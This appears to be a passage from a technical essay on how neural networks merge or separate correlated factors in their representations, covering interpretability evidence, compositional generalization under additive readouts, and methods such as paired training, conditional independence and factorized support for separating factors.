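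Widening the autoencoder also helps to identify the source of mixing. If two features separate once the autoencoder has more latents, the model's activations already contained the information needed to separate them. If they stay together, the result is ambiguous, because the autoencoder may still be too narrow. A more direct check is to change one factor in the text while keeping the others fixed and look at the activations themselves.

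### Can a multidimensional feature be split?

Even a perfect list of features would leave the question of which ones belong in the same block. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, offer a test for this. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift divides it into two parts that meet one of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
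- The parts are never active at the same time, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

Real features rarely meet either condition exactly, so two scores measure how close they come. The first is the mutual information that remains between a feature's parts after the rotation that reduces it most. The second is the largest share of points that lie close to zero along any one direction. A feature is hard to split if the first score is high and the second is low.

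They grouped similar latents from GPT-2's sparse autoencoders into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster. The circles for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They could not interpret most of the other high-scoring clusters, so it is unclear how common such features are.

Engels and colleagues found the circles using sparse autoencoders, so they also checked that the models use them. They had Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the activation at the day's token to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation at that token. The circle also appears when the activations are plotted directly, so it can't be merely a product of the autoencoder.

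However, this test doesn't identify blocks that encode several factors. The circle of days is irreducible but represents one factor. The test is also statistical, so, like independent subspace analysis, it can treat two cleanly separated factors as a single feature. For example, it does this if x and y fill a square evenly except for one missing corner. If x and y instead follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the test splits them into their sum and difference rather than x and y.

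A smaller experiment comes closer to showing a block with two factors. When the text read "very early on Monday", Mistral's activation moved along the circle towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. The activation's position in the plane therefore depends on both the day and the time of day. One could also say that the plane encodes a single factor, the time within the week. To decide between these descriptions, we would need to know whether the model also encodes the time of day elsewhere, independently of the day.

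A feature's shape alone doesn't show how the feature arose. Prieto and colleagues found that the months form a circle because of which months occur together in the text. But networks that learn modular addition also arrange numbers in circles, although no numbers are correlated in their training data. These circles arise because the networks use sines and cosines to do the calculation.

In a similar test, a network learned the relative positions of US cities and stored their coordinates as a map. Keeping only the directions that encode the coordinates lowered its accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing those directions lowered it to 22.4%. The map reflects what the task requires and does not mean that the network merged the cities' features.

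### What single neurons encode

Several researchers argued in 2026 that tools such as sparse autoencoders may be unnecessary because individual neurons are already fairly easy to interpret. These neurons are the hidden units of a transformer's MLP blocks, which process each token's activations separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that these neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder latents do.

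In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Many neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, respond to seemingly unrelated things. Cammarata attributes this mainly to the network's architecture, because ordinary design improvements make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

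Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in unrelated texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

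A model may still need many neurons for each token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons they tested in one model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number grew about twentyfold.

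Even if every neuron responded to a single clear concept, the factors could still share a block. A neuron that responds only to red triangles is easy to interpret, but it depends on both colour and shape. A layer with one such neuron for every combination is like the 1,000-unit one-hot code. Summing the activations of the neurons for red shapes shows whether the shape is red, but no invertible linear map can split the layer into separate blocks for colour and shape. Counting unrelated concepts also misses the merging expected from correlation, because correlated factors, such as a person's height and foot length, are usually related.

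## Which new combinations can a partly factorized network handle?

A network that encodes x and y in one block and z in another can handle a new combination (x, y, z) if its training data included the pair (x, y) and the value z, even if the two never occurred together. For example, suppose shape and colour share a block and position has its own. A network trained on red cubes on the left and green balls on the right has a basis for handling red cubes on the right. It has no such basis for green cubes, because training never determined how later layers should use the shared block's response to that pair.

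Even the red cube on the right is not guaranteed. The blocks have to stay separate on new combinations, and later layers have to combine them in a way that carries over. The simplest suitable rule is an *additive readout*, which computes one number from each block and adds the two:

output = u(x, y) + v(z)

The function u can treat every pair of x and y differently, but z must contribute the same amount whatever x and y are.

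### How many combinations training needs

If each factor has ten values, the additive readout has 100 unknown values for u and 10 for v. Adding a constant to u and subtracting it from v doesn't change any output, so training needs at least 109 combinations to determine the readout. A readout with a separate function for each factor has 30 unknown values and two such free constants, so it needs at least 28 combinations. If all three factors share a block, each of the 1,000 combinations has its own unknown value.

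| Blocks | Training combinations needed | New combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| x, y and z separate | 28 | 972 |
| x and y merged | 109 | 891 |
| All merged | 1,000 | 0 |

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* describes a training set of this minimum size, made up of one anchor combination and every combination that differs from it in a single factor. With k factors of n values each, the set contains 1 + k(n − 1) combinations, which is 1 + 3 × 9 = 28 here. Treating the merged pair as one factor with 100 values raises the total to 1 + 99 + 9 = 109.

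When there are many factors, merging one pair requires few extra training combinations. With six factors of ten values each, full factorization needs 55 of the million possible combinations, and merging one pair raises this to 136. But the training data must contain all 100 pairs of values from the merged factors. In the three-factor case, if only 60 of these pairs occur, 69 combinations are enough to determine the output for 600 combinations. The other 400 remain undetermined, however much data we add about the 60 pairs.

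### Why the combinations must be connected

The right number of combinations is not enough. Imagine a point for each pair (x, y), a point for each value of z, and a line for each training combination that joins its pair to its z. The additive readout can work out a new combination if a path of lines connects its two points. For example, if p and q are two pairs, training on (p, 1), (q, 1) and (q, 2) determines

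f(p, 2) = f(p, 1) − f(q, 1) + f(q, 2)

If 50 of the pairs occur only with z from 1 to 5, and the other 50 only with z from 6 to 10, training on all 500 of these combinations still doesn't determine the output for a pair from one group with a z from the other. Adding 1 to u for the first 50 pairs and subtracting 1 from v for z from 1 to 5 leaves every training output unchanged but shifts the outputs for the new combinations. A single training example that combines a pair from one group with a z from the other would determine all of these outputs.

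With three separate blocks, even a connected training set can fail to determine the readout. For example, if x and y always take the same value, shared values of z can still link all the training combinations, but there is no way to tell from the data how much of the output comes from x and how much from y. To determine the readout, the training set must contain 28 linearly independent combinations.

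### How leaks become errors

So far the blocks have been perfectly separate, but real blocks still depend somewhat on each other's factors. Suppose a unit meant to encode z has activation z + 0.2x. The extra term is harmless because the readout can use the block that encodes x to subtract it. If the activation is instead z + 0.2xz, the extra term depends on both factors at once, and an additive readout can't subtract it.

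The resulting error can be large even when the interaction is small. In the 2-by-2 example with activations 0, 1, 1 and 3, the interaction was 0.25 in size and accounted for only about 5% of the variance. Suppose the unit's two factors are separate blocks, (1,1) is left out of training, and the readout gives the unit a weight of 1. The three training combinations are consistent with an activation of 2 at (1,1), but the actual activation is 3, so the output is wrong by 1. This error is four times the interaction because it combines the interactions of all four cells. Its square is 84% of the unit's total variance.

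Longer paths between training combinations can make this worse. The error here combines four interactions, as it does with any single anchor. With 100 pairs and ten values of z, a minimal training set can contain a path of 19 lines, which raises the number to 20. Extra training combinations average out much of this error. If only one of the 1,000 combinations is missing, the error is 1.12 times that combination's own interaction. Training sets that determine the readout can therefore differ greatly in how much they amplify a leak.

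### Targets that are not sums

Perfect separation doesn't help an additive readout if the target isn't a sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, give the example of judging whether two items belong to the same hidden group. Let A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, with a correct output of 1 for the same group and −1 for different groups. Any sum of a function of the first item and a function of the second satisfies

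f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

The correct outputs add up to 2 on the left and −2 on the right. A network can memorize pairs from its training data, but an additive rule cannot get these four right if they are all new. (The bright-spot decoders faced a similar obstacle, since a spot is the product of a row pattern and a column pattern.)

Lippl and Stachenfeld prove a general version of this limit for *kernel models*, which keep a representation fixed and train only a linear readout. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share. The output for a new input is then a sum of functions of its individual values and of those groups of values that occurred together in training. They call this *conjunction-wise additivity*. If x and y occurred together but neither occurred with z, the output is

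f_x(x) + f_y(y) + f_z(z) + f_xy(x, y)

This has the same form as the readout of a partly factorized network, because the terms for x and y add up to a single function u(x, y).

Some tasks need the joint term. In one that Lippl and Stachenfeld call *context dependence*, an input's category depends on feature 1 in some contexts and on feature 2 in others. No sum of separate functions of the context, feature 1 and feature 2 gets every category right. When the two features indicate different categories, switching the context must raise the sum for some inputs and lower it for others, but in a sum of separate functions, the same switch always changes the total by the same amount.

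A readout that merges context with feature 1 can solve the task. Feature 1 can contribute +10 or −10 in context 1 and nothing in context 2, while feature 2 always contributes +1 or −1. The sign of the sum then gives the correct category, even for new pairs of features. So when later layers can only add, partial factorization can work where full factorization fails, provided the right factors share a block.

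### Memorization and shortcuts

A network that can represent the right rule may not learn it in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld first examined the sum of two numbers from −4 to 4, a target that needs no joint term. The training set contained every pair in which at least one number belonged to a small set of values, such as only 0. If the representation also had units for specific pairs, the network learned to use those units for part of each training sum. These units contribute nothing to a new pair, so its predicted sum is too close to zero. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*.

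Let S be the share of the representation devoted to each number, so that 1 − 2S is the share devoted to specific pairs. The predicted sum is then the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

The table shows the predictions for 3 + 4 when that pair is new.

| Values with complete rows and columns in training | No units for pairs | 20% for pairs | 60% for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4.67 | 1.75 |
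| −1, 0, 1 | 7 | 6.00 | 3.50 |
| −2 to 2 | 7 | 6.36 | 4.38 |

Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in convolutional networks that added numbers represented by images of handwritten digits. When the digits were closer together, more of the activity in an intermediate layer was specific to particular pairs, and the predictions shrank more. The first convolutional layers combine only nearby pixels, so closer digits are merged earlier, which supports the idea that early merging can harm generalization. Distance had a similar effect in residual networks and vision transformers trained on photographs, though the effect was much weaker in the transformers.

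The context task showed a different failure, *shortcut bias*. In its hardest version, the training set left out every input in which feature 1 indicated category 2 and feature 2 indicated category 1. Always answering category 1 in context 1 and category 2 in context 2 was correct for two thirds of the remaining data, but is always wrong on the missing inputs. Some kernel models got every missing input right and others got every one wrong, depending on the depth and type of network that produced the representation. The deep networks scored below chance in this version, but above chance in an easier one in which context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers.

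### Building the rule into a decoder

One way to avoid these failures is to have the network combine its blocks only by adding them. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* studies autoencoders whose decoder draws one image for each block and adds the images. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) prove that if such a network reconstructs its training images perfectly, each learned block matches one true block, although factors inside a block may stay mixed. The decoder also correctly draws every new combination of familiar block values. The factors can be correlated, and the network needs no labels for them.

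The theorem requires that the true images also be sums, that they depend on the factors in a sufficiently nonlinear way, and that the training data form one connected region. If the data form two separate regions, the learned blocks can swap roles between them. Disconnected data also cause the undetermined constant in a readout, which is a different problem.

In one test, images showed two balls at different heights, but the training set never included images with both in the upper half. The networks were then scored on those images by how well the learned blocks matched the true heights. The average score was 89.5 out of 100 with an additive decoder and 73.7 with an ordinary one. When the balls could also move sideways, the two coordinates of each ball shared a block. The guarantee then covers new pairings of the balls' positions, but not a position that a ball never occupied in training.

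An additive decoder can't draw one ball in front of another, because the front ball has to replace part of the image instead of adding to it. Lachapelle and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which smaller blocks give a stronger guarantee but restrict the images the decoder can produce. They leave open whether a network could learn the right division into blocks from data.

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, by Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, allows other rules for combining blocks, provided the designer knows the rule and builds it into the network. The training images showed two simple shapes, one of which always kept its standard form while the other varied. This is the anchor design described above, with each shape as a block. An ordinary network fitted these images but failed when both shapes varied, while a network that drew each shape separately and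 then laid one over the other succeeded. If the shapes overlap, the training set must also show every part of the rear shape uncovered at least once.

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, let the blocks interact in a limited way. Their most general result covers decoders of the form

output = u(x, y) + v(z) + a·xz + b·yz

where a and b are constants. If x, y and z are known numbers, the two products add only two unknowns, so the minimum for ten values per factor rises from 109 to 111. The theorem itself concerns continuous factors that the network has to learn. It works because a polynomial of limited degree is determined everywhere once we know it on a small region.

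The limit on interaction must also hold for new combinations, but Brady and colleagues did not try to enforce it for them. Their experiments tested only whether blocks separate. Penalizing surplus latent information and interaction between blocks raised one separation score for a transformer-based autoencoder from 57.0% to 95.0% on images of simple shapes, and from 54.8% to 83.8% on rendered scenes.

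### New pairs inside a merged block

None of these guarantees covers a new pair (x, y) when x and y share a block, but a network may still handle one. Träuble and colleagues tested this on the Shapes3D model whose latents mixed object size with viewing angle. The model reconstructed six images whose combinations of size and angle had zero probability in training. The latents for these images also fell where linear extrapolation from the training images would place them.

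The result makes sense if the block stores something like x + y and x − y, because a linear readout that separates the factors on familiar pairs then works for new pairs too. It wouldn't if the block had a separate unit for each pair. Predicting how a network will handle new pairs therefore requires knowing how a block encodes its factors, as well as which factors share it. The evidence is limited because Träuble and colleagues chose the model with the best DCI score out of 180 and showed individual examples, so we don't know how often such models succeed.

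Earlier studies disagreed about whether disentanglement helps a model handle new combinations of factors. According to Liang and colleagues, Montero and colleagues concluded in 2021 and 2022 that a model's ability to combine factors in new ways can be largely unrelated to how well it separates them. Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that even well-separated representations did not guarantee better results on new combinations. Other studies reported benefits.

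Partial factorization may explain some of the disagreement, because the studies withheld different kinds of combinations. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests by how many factor values a new image may share with the nearest training image. Suppose the factors are shape, size and colour. If the test withholds small blue cubes but training includes small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects, a network that merges shape and size into one block can still succeed. If training includes no small cubes, the merged block has never encoded that pair.

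Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks on six datasets. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most reached nearly 100% accuracy when every pair had occurred in training, but struggled on pairs withheld from training. The contrast was weaker on other datasets, where some networks had trouble even with familiar pairs. We would expect this pattern if the networks merged pairs of factors, but networks without merged blocks can also fail on new pairs, so the accuracy results don't show that merging occurred. Camposampiero and colleagues consider success on a new pair impossible if its factors are merged, which is too strong given the reconstructions by Träuble and colleagues.

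Processing the factors separately improved accuracy on new combinations. On I-RAVEN, a dataset of simple geometric figures, a standard network identified all the factors of a new combination correctly 11.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 66.2% when each factor had its own first layer and the results passed one at a time through the same later layers. Completely separate networks reached 76.1% but needed several times as many parameters.

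### Data diversity in vision models

The minimum counts assume that the representation already separates the factors on combinations absent from training. Learning such a representation can take many more combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks to recognize two factors, such as a digit and its colour, and varied the number of combinations in training. When each factor had three values and each value was paired with two values of the other factor, accuracy was nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but digit accuracy was about 78 percentage points lower on new ones.

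They then measured how well a sum of one vector per factor value described the networks' representations. As the share of combinations in training grew, the results fell into roughly three stages:

| Share of combinations in training | Representation | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Factors hard to recognize even with a new linear probe | About chance |
| 25–75% | Factors recognizable, sum only partly accurate | 60–80% |
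| Over 75% | Sum explains over 80% of the variance | Over 90% on most datasets |

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network represents each input as exactly the sum of one vector per factor, seeing each value with two values of the other factor is enough to handle all new combinations. With ten values per factor, that is 20 of the 100 combinations, close to the minimum of 19 for an additive readout. The combinations also have to connect all the values. With four values per factor, for example, the training data could include every combination of values 1 and 2 and every combination of values 3 and 4. Each value would then have two partners, but the data would not determine how to treat a pair that mixes the two groups. The gap between 20% and 75% suggests that networks need so many combinations to learn to separate the factors, not to read them out.

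They also found that four times as many images of the same combinations helped little, and accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 points lower. However, this test used three values per factor and paired each value with only one partner. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, the labels don't show whether the network should rely on shape or colour, and extra images of red 3s can't resolve this. More images might help when the training combinations are connected.

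In another test, Uselis and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed and gave each factor more values, always leaving one partner per value out of training. Accuracy on new combinations rose. But the share of combinations in training also rose, from 67% with three values to 90% with ten, so the test doesn't separate the effect of more values from the effect of seeing a larger share of combinations.

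Large pretrained models have only partly learned such a sum. Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each factor value from how models such as CLIP and DINOv2 represented that value with two partners. The best model for each dataset recognized at least one factor with over 90% accuracy in new combinations, but no model was perfect.

Their 2026 follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, compared many more pretrained models. After the researchers rescaled the activations so that a few strong directions would not dominate, sums of factor vectors explained 40–60% of the variance (R²), compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The directions for different factors were also closer to perpendicular than in an untrained network, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 instead of 0.32. Linear probes trained on 10%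 of all combinations were more accurate on new combinations in models with higher R².

The follow-up's proof that this additive, perpendicular form is necessary covers only two-valued factors and linear readouts. It also assumes that training on any permitted set of combinations gives exactly the same probabilities for every input. Real networks rarely meet this last condition, so the proof doesn't rule out that a less regular representation could perform well.

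Like an averaged DCI score, R² doesn't show whether a model has merged one pair of factors or lets every factor leak slightly into the others. A model with one merged pair could be reliable on any new combination if that pair's values had occurred together in training, while a model with slight leaks among all factors could make errors on all kinds of new combinations. Adding a joint term for one pair at a time would help distinguish the two cases.

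## How can merged factors be separated?

Reversible mixing is easier to undo, because a map applied to the finished representation can separate the factors. When the mixing is irreversible, separating the factors requires retraining the layers that discarded the difference between them, using the original inputs, where that difference may still be present. Depending on the method, separation requires labels, pairs of related inputs, an assumption about which combinations of factors are possible, or new data.

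### A few labels after training

Träuble and colleagues corrected VAEs that had merged object size and viewing angle. They took a small set of images labeled with both factors and used a decision-tree probe to find the two latents most important for predicting the factors. They then fitted a linear regression from these latents to the factors and replaced the latents with its predictions. If the factors are x and y and the latents are x + y and x − y, the regression can recover x as half the sum of the latents and y as half their difference.

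The table gives the mean pairwise entanglement score for size and viewing angle on Shapes3D, where a smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

| Training data | No labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| σ = 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A hundred labels removed most of the excess entanglement, but at σ = 0.2 the score levelled off at 0.15, about twice the score of the other pairs. Since 10,000 labels did no better than 1,000, a shortage of labels can't explain the remaining entanglement. Some models may have spread the two factors over more than two latents, and Träuble and colleagues say the method fails in that case.

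The linear correction also fails for categories without a natural order, such as colours. Suppose a latent places red at 0, blue at 1 and green at 2, while the labels number red as 0, green as 1 and blue as 2. The best straight line predicts 0.5 for red, 1 for blue and 1.5 for green, so it labels blue as green. A small nonlinear network trained with 1,000 labels did better, lowering the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, and from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle. But for size and viewing angle it only reached 0.26, which is worse than linear regression with 100 labels.

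Neither correction can separate factors that the encoder has mixed irreversibly. If the encoder kept only x + y, no function of the latents can recover x and y, however many labels are available.

### Pairs that differ in one factor

Paired training uses pairs of images that differ in only one factor, without factor labels. Neighbouring frames from a video of a robot arm might provide such pairs. Träuble and colleagues tested a method called Ada-GVAE, which encodes both images and compares the two distributions for each latent. It treats the latent that differs most as the one that changed, averages the others across the two images, and then tries to reconstruct both images.

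This causes reconstruction errors when a code merges factors. Suppose one image has x = 1, y = 1 and the other has x = 2, y = 1. With latents x + y and x − y, their codes are (2, 0) and (3, 1). Both latents differ, but the method allows only one to differ. If it averages the second, the codes become (2, 0.5) and (3, 0.5), which decode incorrectly to x = 1.25, y = 0.75 and x = 1.75, y = 1.25. If x and y had separate latents, averaging the unchanged one would cause no error.

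Training on pairs of images can separate correlated factors even when the pairs preserve the correlation. When one of the correlated factors changed, Träuble and colleagues drew its new value from those that normally occur with the other factor's value, so the two images usually differed very little. They trained 360 models this way on three versions of Shapes3D. These models separated the factors much better than unsupervised ones did, and many reached a perfect DCI score whatever the strength of the correlation. A perfect score rules out the kind of merged pair that an average DCI score can hide. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs in which at least one of the correlated factors could change freely, gave similar results.

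Paired training shapes the encoder, so it can prevent irreversible mixing if the images show both factors and the VAE's penalty doesn't remove the weaker direction. A network that has already lost the information needs retraining. Suitable pairs may be impossible to obtain, since nobody can change only a person's sex or race between two photographs.

### Labels during training

If the training data have labels for the factors, a network can learn to predict each factor from a separate block of its representation. The blocks may still mix factors, because information about a correlated factor helps to compensate for noise. A common remedy is to penalize the *mutual information* between blocks, which is zero when they are statistically independent.

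Funke and colleagues prove that this remedy must lose information if the factors are correlated. If the block b_x determines x and the block b_y determines y, the blocks share at least as much information as the factors do:

I(b_x; b_y) ≥ I(x; y) > 0

Independent blocks share no information, so at least one of them must be incomplete.

The loss can be severe. Let x be 1 for a man's face and 0 for a woman's, and let y be 1 if the person smiles and 0 otherwise. Suppose each value occurs half the time and x = y in 90% of the images, so the correlation is 0.8. If b_x stores x perfectly and b_y is independent of b_x, predictions of y from b_y can be correct at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

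Funke and colleagues instead minimize conditional mutual information, which some of the measures above also use. The aim is

I(b_x; b_y | x) = 0 and I(b_x; b_y | y) = 0

Among images with the same x, b_x must not help predict b_y, and the same must hold among images with the same y. Blocks that store exactly x and exactly y meet this requirement, however strongly the factors are correlated. A b_x that also stores y violates it, because among the men's faces b_x still helps predict who is smiling.

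To enforce this, they select images with the same value of one factor and shuffle the other blocks among them. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the shuffled codes from the real ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. In the regression example with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional objective leads to a solution that predicts each factor from its own measurement alone, and this solution predicts equally well when the correlation disappears.

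They also trained networks on celebrity photographs selected so that sex and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions on validation images.

| Faces | Labels only | Independent blocks | Conditionally independent blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women not smiling (common) | 4% | 24% | 9% |
| Men smiling (common) | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Women smiling (rare) | 33% | 11% | 19% |
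| Men not smiling (rare) | 49% | 26% | 25% |

The conditional objective roughly halved errors on rare combinations but roughly doubled them on common ones. Full independence also reduced errors on rare combinations, but it greatly increased them on common ones. In a version with one latent per factor, DCI on uncorrelated test images was 0.46 with labels only, 0.60 with independent blocks and 0.81 with conditionally independent blocks. Because there are only two factors, this average includes no other pairs that could hide the merging.

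With labels for only 5% of the images per attribute, the method still did better than the other two objectives when the correlation changed. But it works only for discrete factors, and it needs more computation as the number of factors and values grows. Like paired training, it can prevent irreversible mixing but can't recover information that is missing from the input.

If x and y are always equal, the conditions also don't determine which block represents which factor. A block that detects smiles would predict sex perfectly in the training data, so swapping the two blocks would violate neither condition.

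### No labels, but an assumption about combinations

In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) replace independence with the weaker requirement that the latents have *factorized* support. This means that every combination of the values the latents take individually must be possible, though some combinations can be much rarer than others.

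Suppose x and y are correlated but fill the whole square from −1 to 1. Latents that store x and y fill the same square, so their support is factorized. The latents (x + y)/2 and (x − y)/2 also range from −1 to 1, but they fill only a diamond. They can't both equal 1, for example, because x would then have to be 2.

The training penalty measures such gaps in each batch of images. For latents i and j, let Z_i and Z_j be the sets of values they take, and let Z_ij be the set of pairs of values that occur together. The penalty is

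Σ_(i<j) max_(p in Z_i × Z_j) min_(q in Z_ij) ‖p − q‖

For each pair of latents, the penalty is the largest distance from any recombined point p to its nearest real point q. In the example, the penalty for the separate latents is close to zero with enough images. For the merged latents it is about 0.71, the distance from the corner (1, 1) to the nearest point of the diamond.

A penalty of zero doesn't prove that the latents are separate. A map that moves points around inside the square but leaves its outline unchanged can mix x and y and still fill the square. The penalty can also be zero when the mixing is irreversible. For example, if one latent stores x + y and the other is constant, every combination of their values occurs. Roth and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction loss to discourage the encoder from discarding information.

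Strong correlation creates another difficulty, because a batch may contain no rare combinations of x and y. Its points then form a narrow band along the diagonal. This band fills a rectangle aligned with the sum and difference axes better than one aligned with the x and y axes, so the penalty can favour merging.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* makes a similar assumption but tests recombinations by generating images from them. The method encodes two images, takes each latent at random from one or the other, and decodes the mixture. One loss uses a separate diffusion model, already trained on the same dataset, to reward realistic results. Another encodes the generated image and rewards latents that match the mixture more closely than the latents of other images.

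Suppose one image has x = 1, y = 1 and another has x = 1, y = −1. If the latents are x + y and x − y, taking the first latent from the first image and the second from the second gives x = 2, y = 0. Because x = 2 is outside the range of the data, the decoder can't produce a realistic image that matches these latents. If the latents were x and y, combining them across images would always give values within the range. Both extra losses helped on uncorrelated Shapes3D, where DCI was 0.18 with reconstruction alone, 0.22 with the realism loss added, 0.60 with the matching loss added instead, and 0.89 with both.

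The two methods have been tested on similar correlated versions of Shapes3D with σ = 0.1. This is a strong correlation, about 0.94 for factors with many evenly spaced values. The later paper calls this setting "0.1 correlation" in its text, but it follows the procedure of Roth and colleagues, who state that a higher σ means a weaker correlation. The table shows DCI disentanglement scores.

| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs |
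|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Factorized support alone | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| β-VAE with factorized support | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Compositional objective | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The first three rows give medians over at least ten runs, and the last gives means over three runs with correlation and ten without. The compositional method also uses a diffusion decoder, so the rows don't isolate the effect of the training objective, but the trends are still informative. Adding factorized support to a β-VAE helped at every level, but with three correlated pairs the score fell to 0.48. A network could reach 0.61 with all three pairs merged, so this score isn't evidence that the pairs separated. The compositional objective's scores barely fell when factors were correlated.

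That stability is somewhat surprising, because the diffusion model learned what is realistic from the same correlated images and might be expected to penalize rare combinations. It may have generalized well enough to accept them. The paper offers no theoretical guarantee. The designer also has to know what kind of factors to expect, since using a mixing rule meant for interchangeable objects lowered DCI on uncorrelated Shapes3D from 0.89 to 0.13.

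### Resampling or collecting new combinations

Changing the training data can remove the cause of merging, but the right change depends on whether some combinations of factors are rare or missing entirely. *Resampling* makes rare combinations count for more, by repeating them or weighting them more heavily in the loss. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 images show the common combinations of two binary factors and 1,000 show the rare ones. If the two combinations within each group are equally frequent, giving each rare image nine times the weight removes the correlation.

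Resampling or reweighting the data to make the factors independent addresses the mechanisms that depend on how often combinations occur. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.9, this would give the sum and the difference equal variance. The network would then learn both at the same speed, and nothing would lead a VAE with enough capacity for both to drop one before the other. The independent prior would also no longer favour entanglement. However, training would be less precise, because an average over the 10,000 weighted images is only about as precise as one over 3,600 equally weighted images.

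Resampling can't create a combination that never occurs in the data. Adding images of the missing combinations addresses the mechanism described by Dorrell and colleagues, in which gaps at the edge of the support make mixed units more efficient. In their linear theory, a few images at the missing corners are enough, even though they hardly change the correlation between factors. For a VAE, a few new images would remove little of the pressure from the prior, so it makes sense to collect images of the missing combinations first and then give them more weight.

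No study seems to have directly compared how the two remedies affect factorization. Indirect evidence suggests that which one works better depends on the network. In experiments by Dorrell and colleagues, missing corners caused more mixing than an equally strong dependence produced by repeating images. But the VAEs that Träuble and colleagues trained on Shapes3D still merged size and viewing angle at σ = 0.4, where the far corners were rare but not missing.

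Missing combinations can be expensive or impossible to collect. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors*, Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues (2022) consider the extreme case in which each kind of object has only one colour in training, as if every fire truck were red. They add a cheap artificial dataset of 50 other shapes in 12 colours, in which shape, colour, texture, lightness and background vary independently. The network learns a block for each factor from this dataset, then uses the shape block to name the real objects and the colour block to name their colours.

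Saranrittichai and colleagues report that this consistently improved recognition of new combinations, including in images of real fruit and clothing. However, when the correlation is complete, the designer has to specify which block each prediction should use, and a poor choice harms performance. The artificial data also help only if the blocks stay separate on real images.

If a trained network has irreversibly mixed two factors, retraining it on better data can still separate them, as long as the architecture lets both through. New images alone won't help if a layer is too narrow or its pooling discards the difference. Separate input streams can prevent mixing in early layers when the designer knows which inputs carry which factors. The stripe images and low-rank penalties that Liang and colleagues tested address mixing in later layers.

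### When is separation worth its cost?

While a correlation holds, a merged code can be both smaller and more accurate. The celebrity photographs show how much the correlation has to change before separation pays off. If rare combinations make up 10% of the images, as in training, the error rates above imply an overall error of about 8% with labels only and 10% with the conditional objective. If all four combinations are equally common, the errors become 23% and 16%. The two methods break even when rare combinations make up about 19% of the images, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. (This assumes that each group's error rate stays the same and that the two groups within each kind are equally common.)

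Overall error is the wrong criterion if mistakes on a rare group matter more. The network trained with labels alone has lower overall error on data like its training set, but it gets almost half of the unsmiling men wrong. Funke and colleagues point out that such systematic errors occur even while the training correlation still holds, and can be catastrophic where fairness matters.

Separating factors may also help when labels for a later task are scarce. Roth and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from the latents of a β-VAE. On uncorrelated data, adding factorized support gave a relative improvement in accuracy of about 4% with many labels and up to 45% with few.

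If the mixing is reversible, one can keep the merged code while the factors stay correlated and fit a correction when the correlation changes, perhaps with as few as 100 labels. Irreversible mixing can't be corrected this way, so anyone who expects the correlation to change should check during training that the representation still distinguishes the factors.
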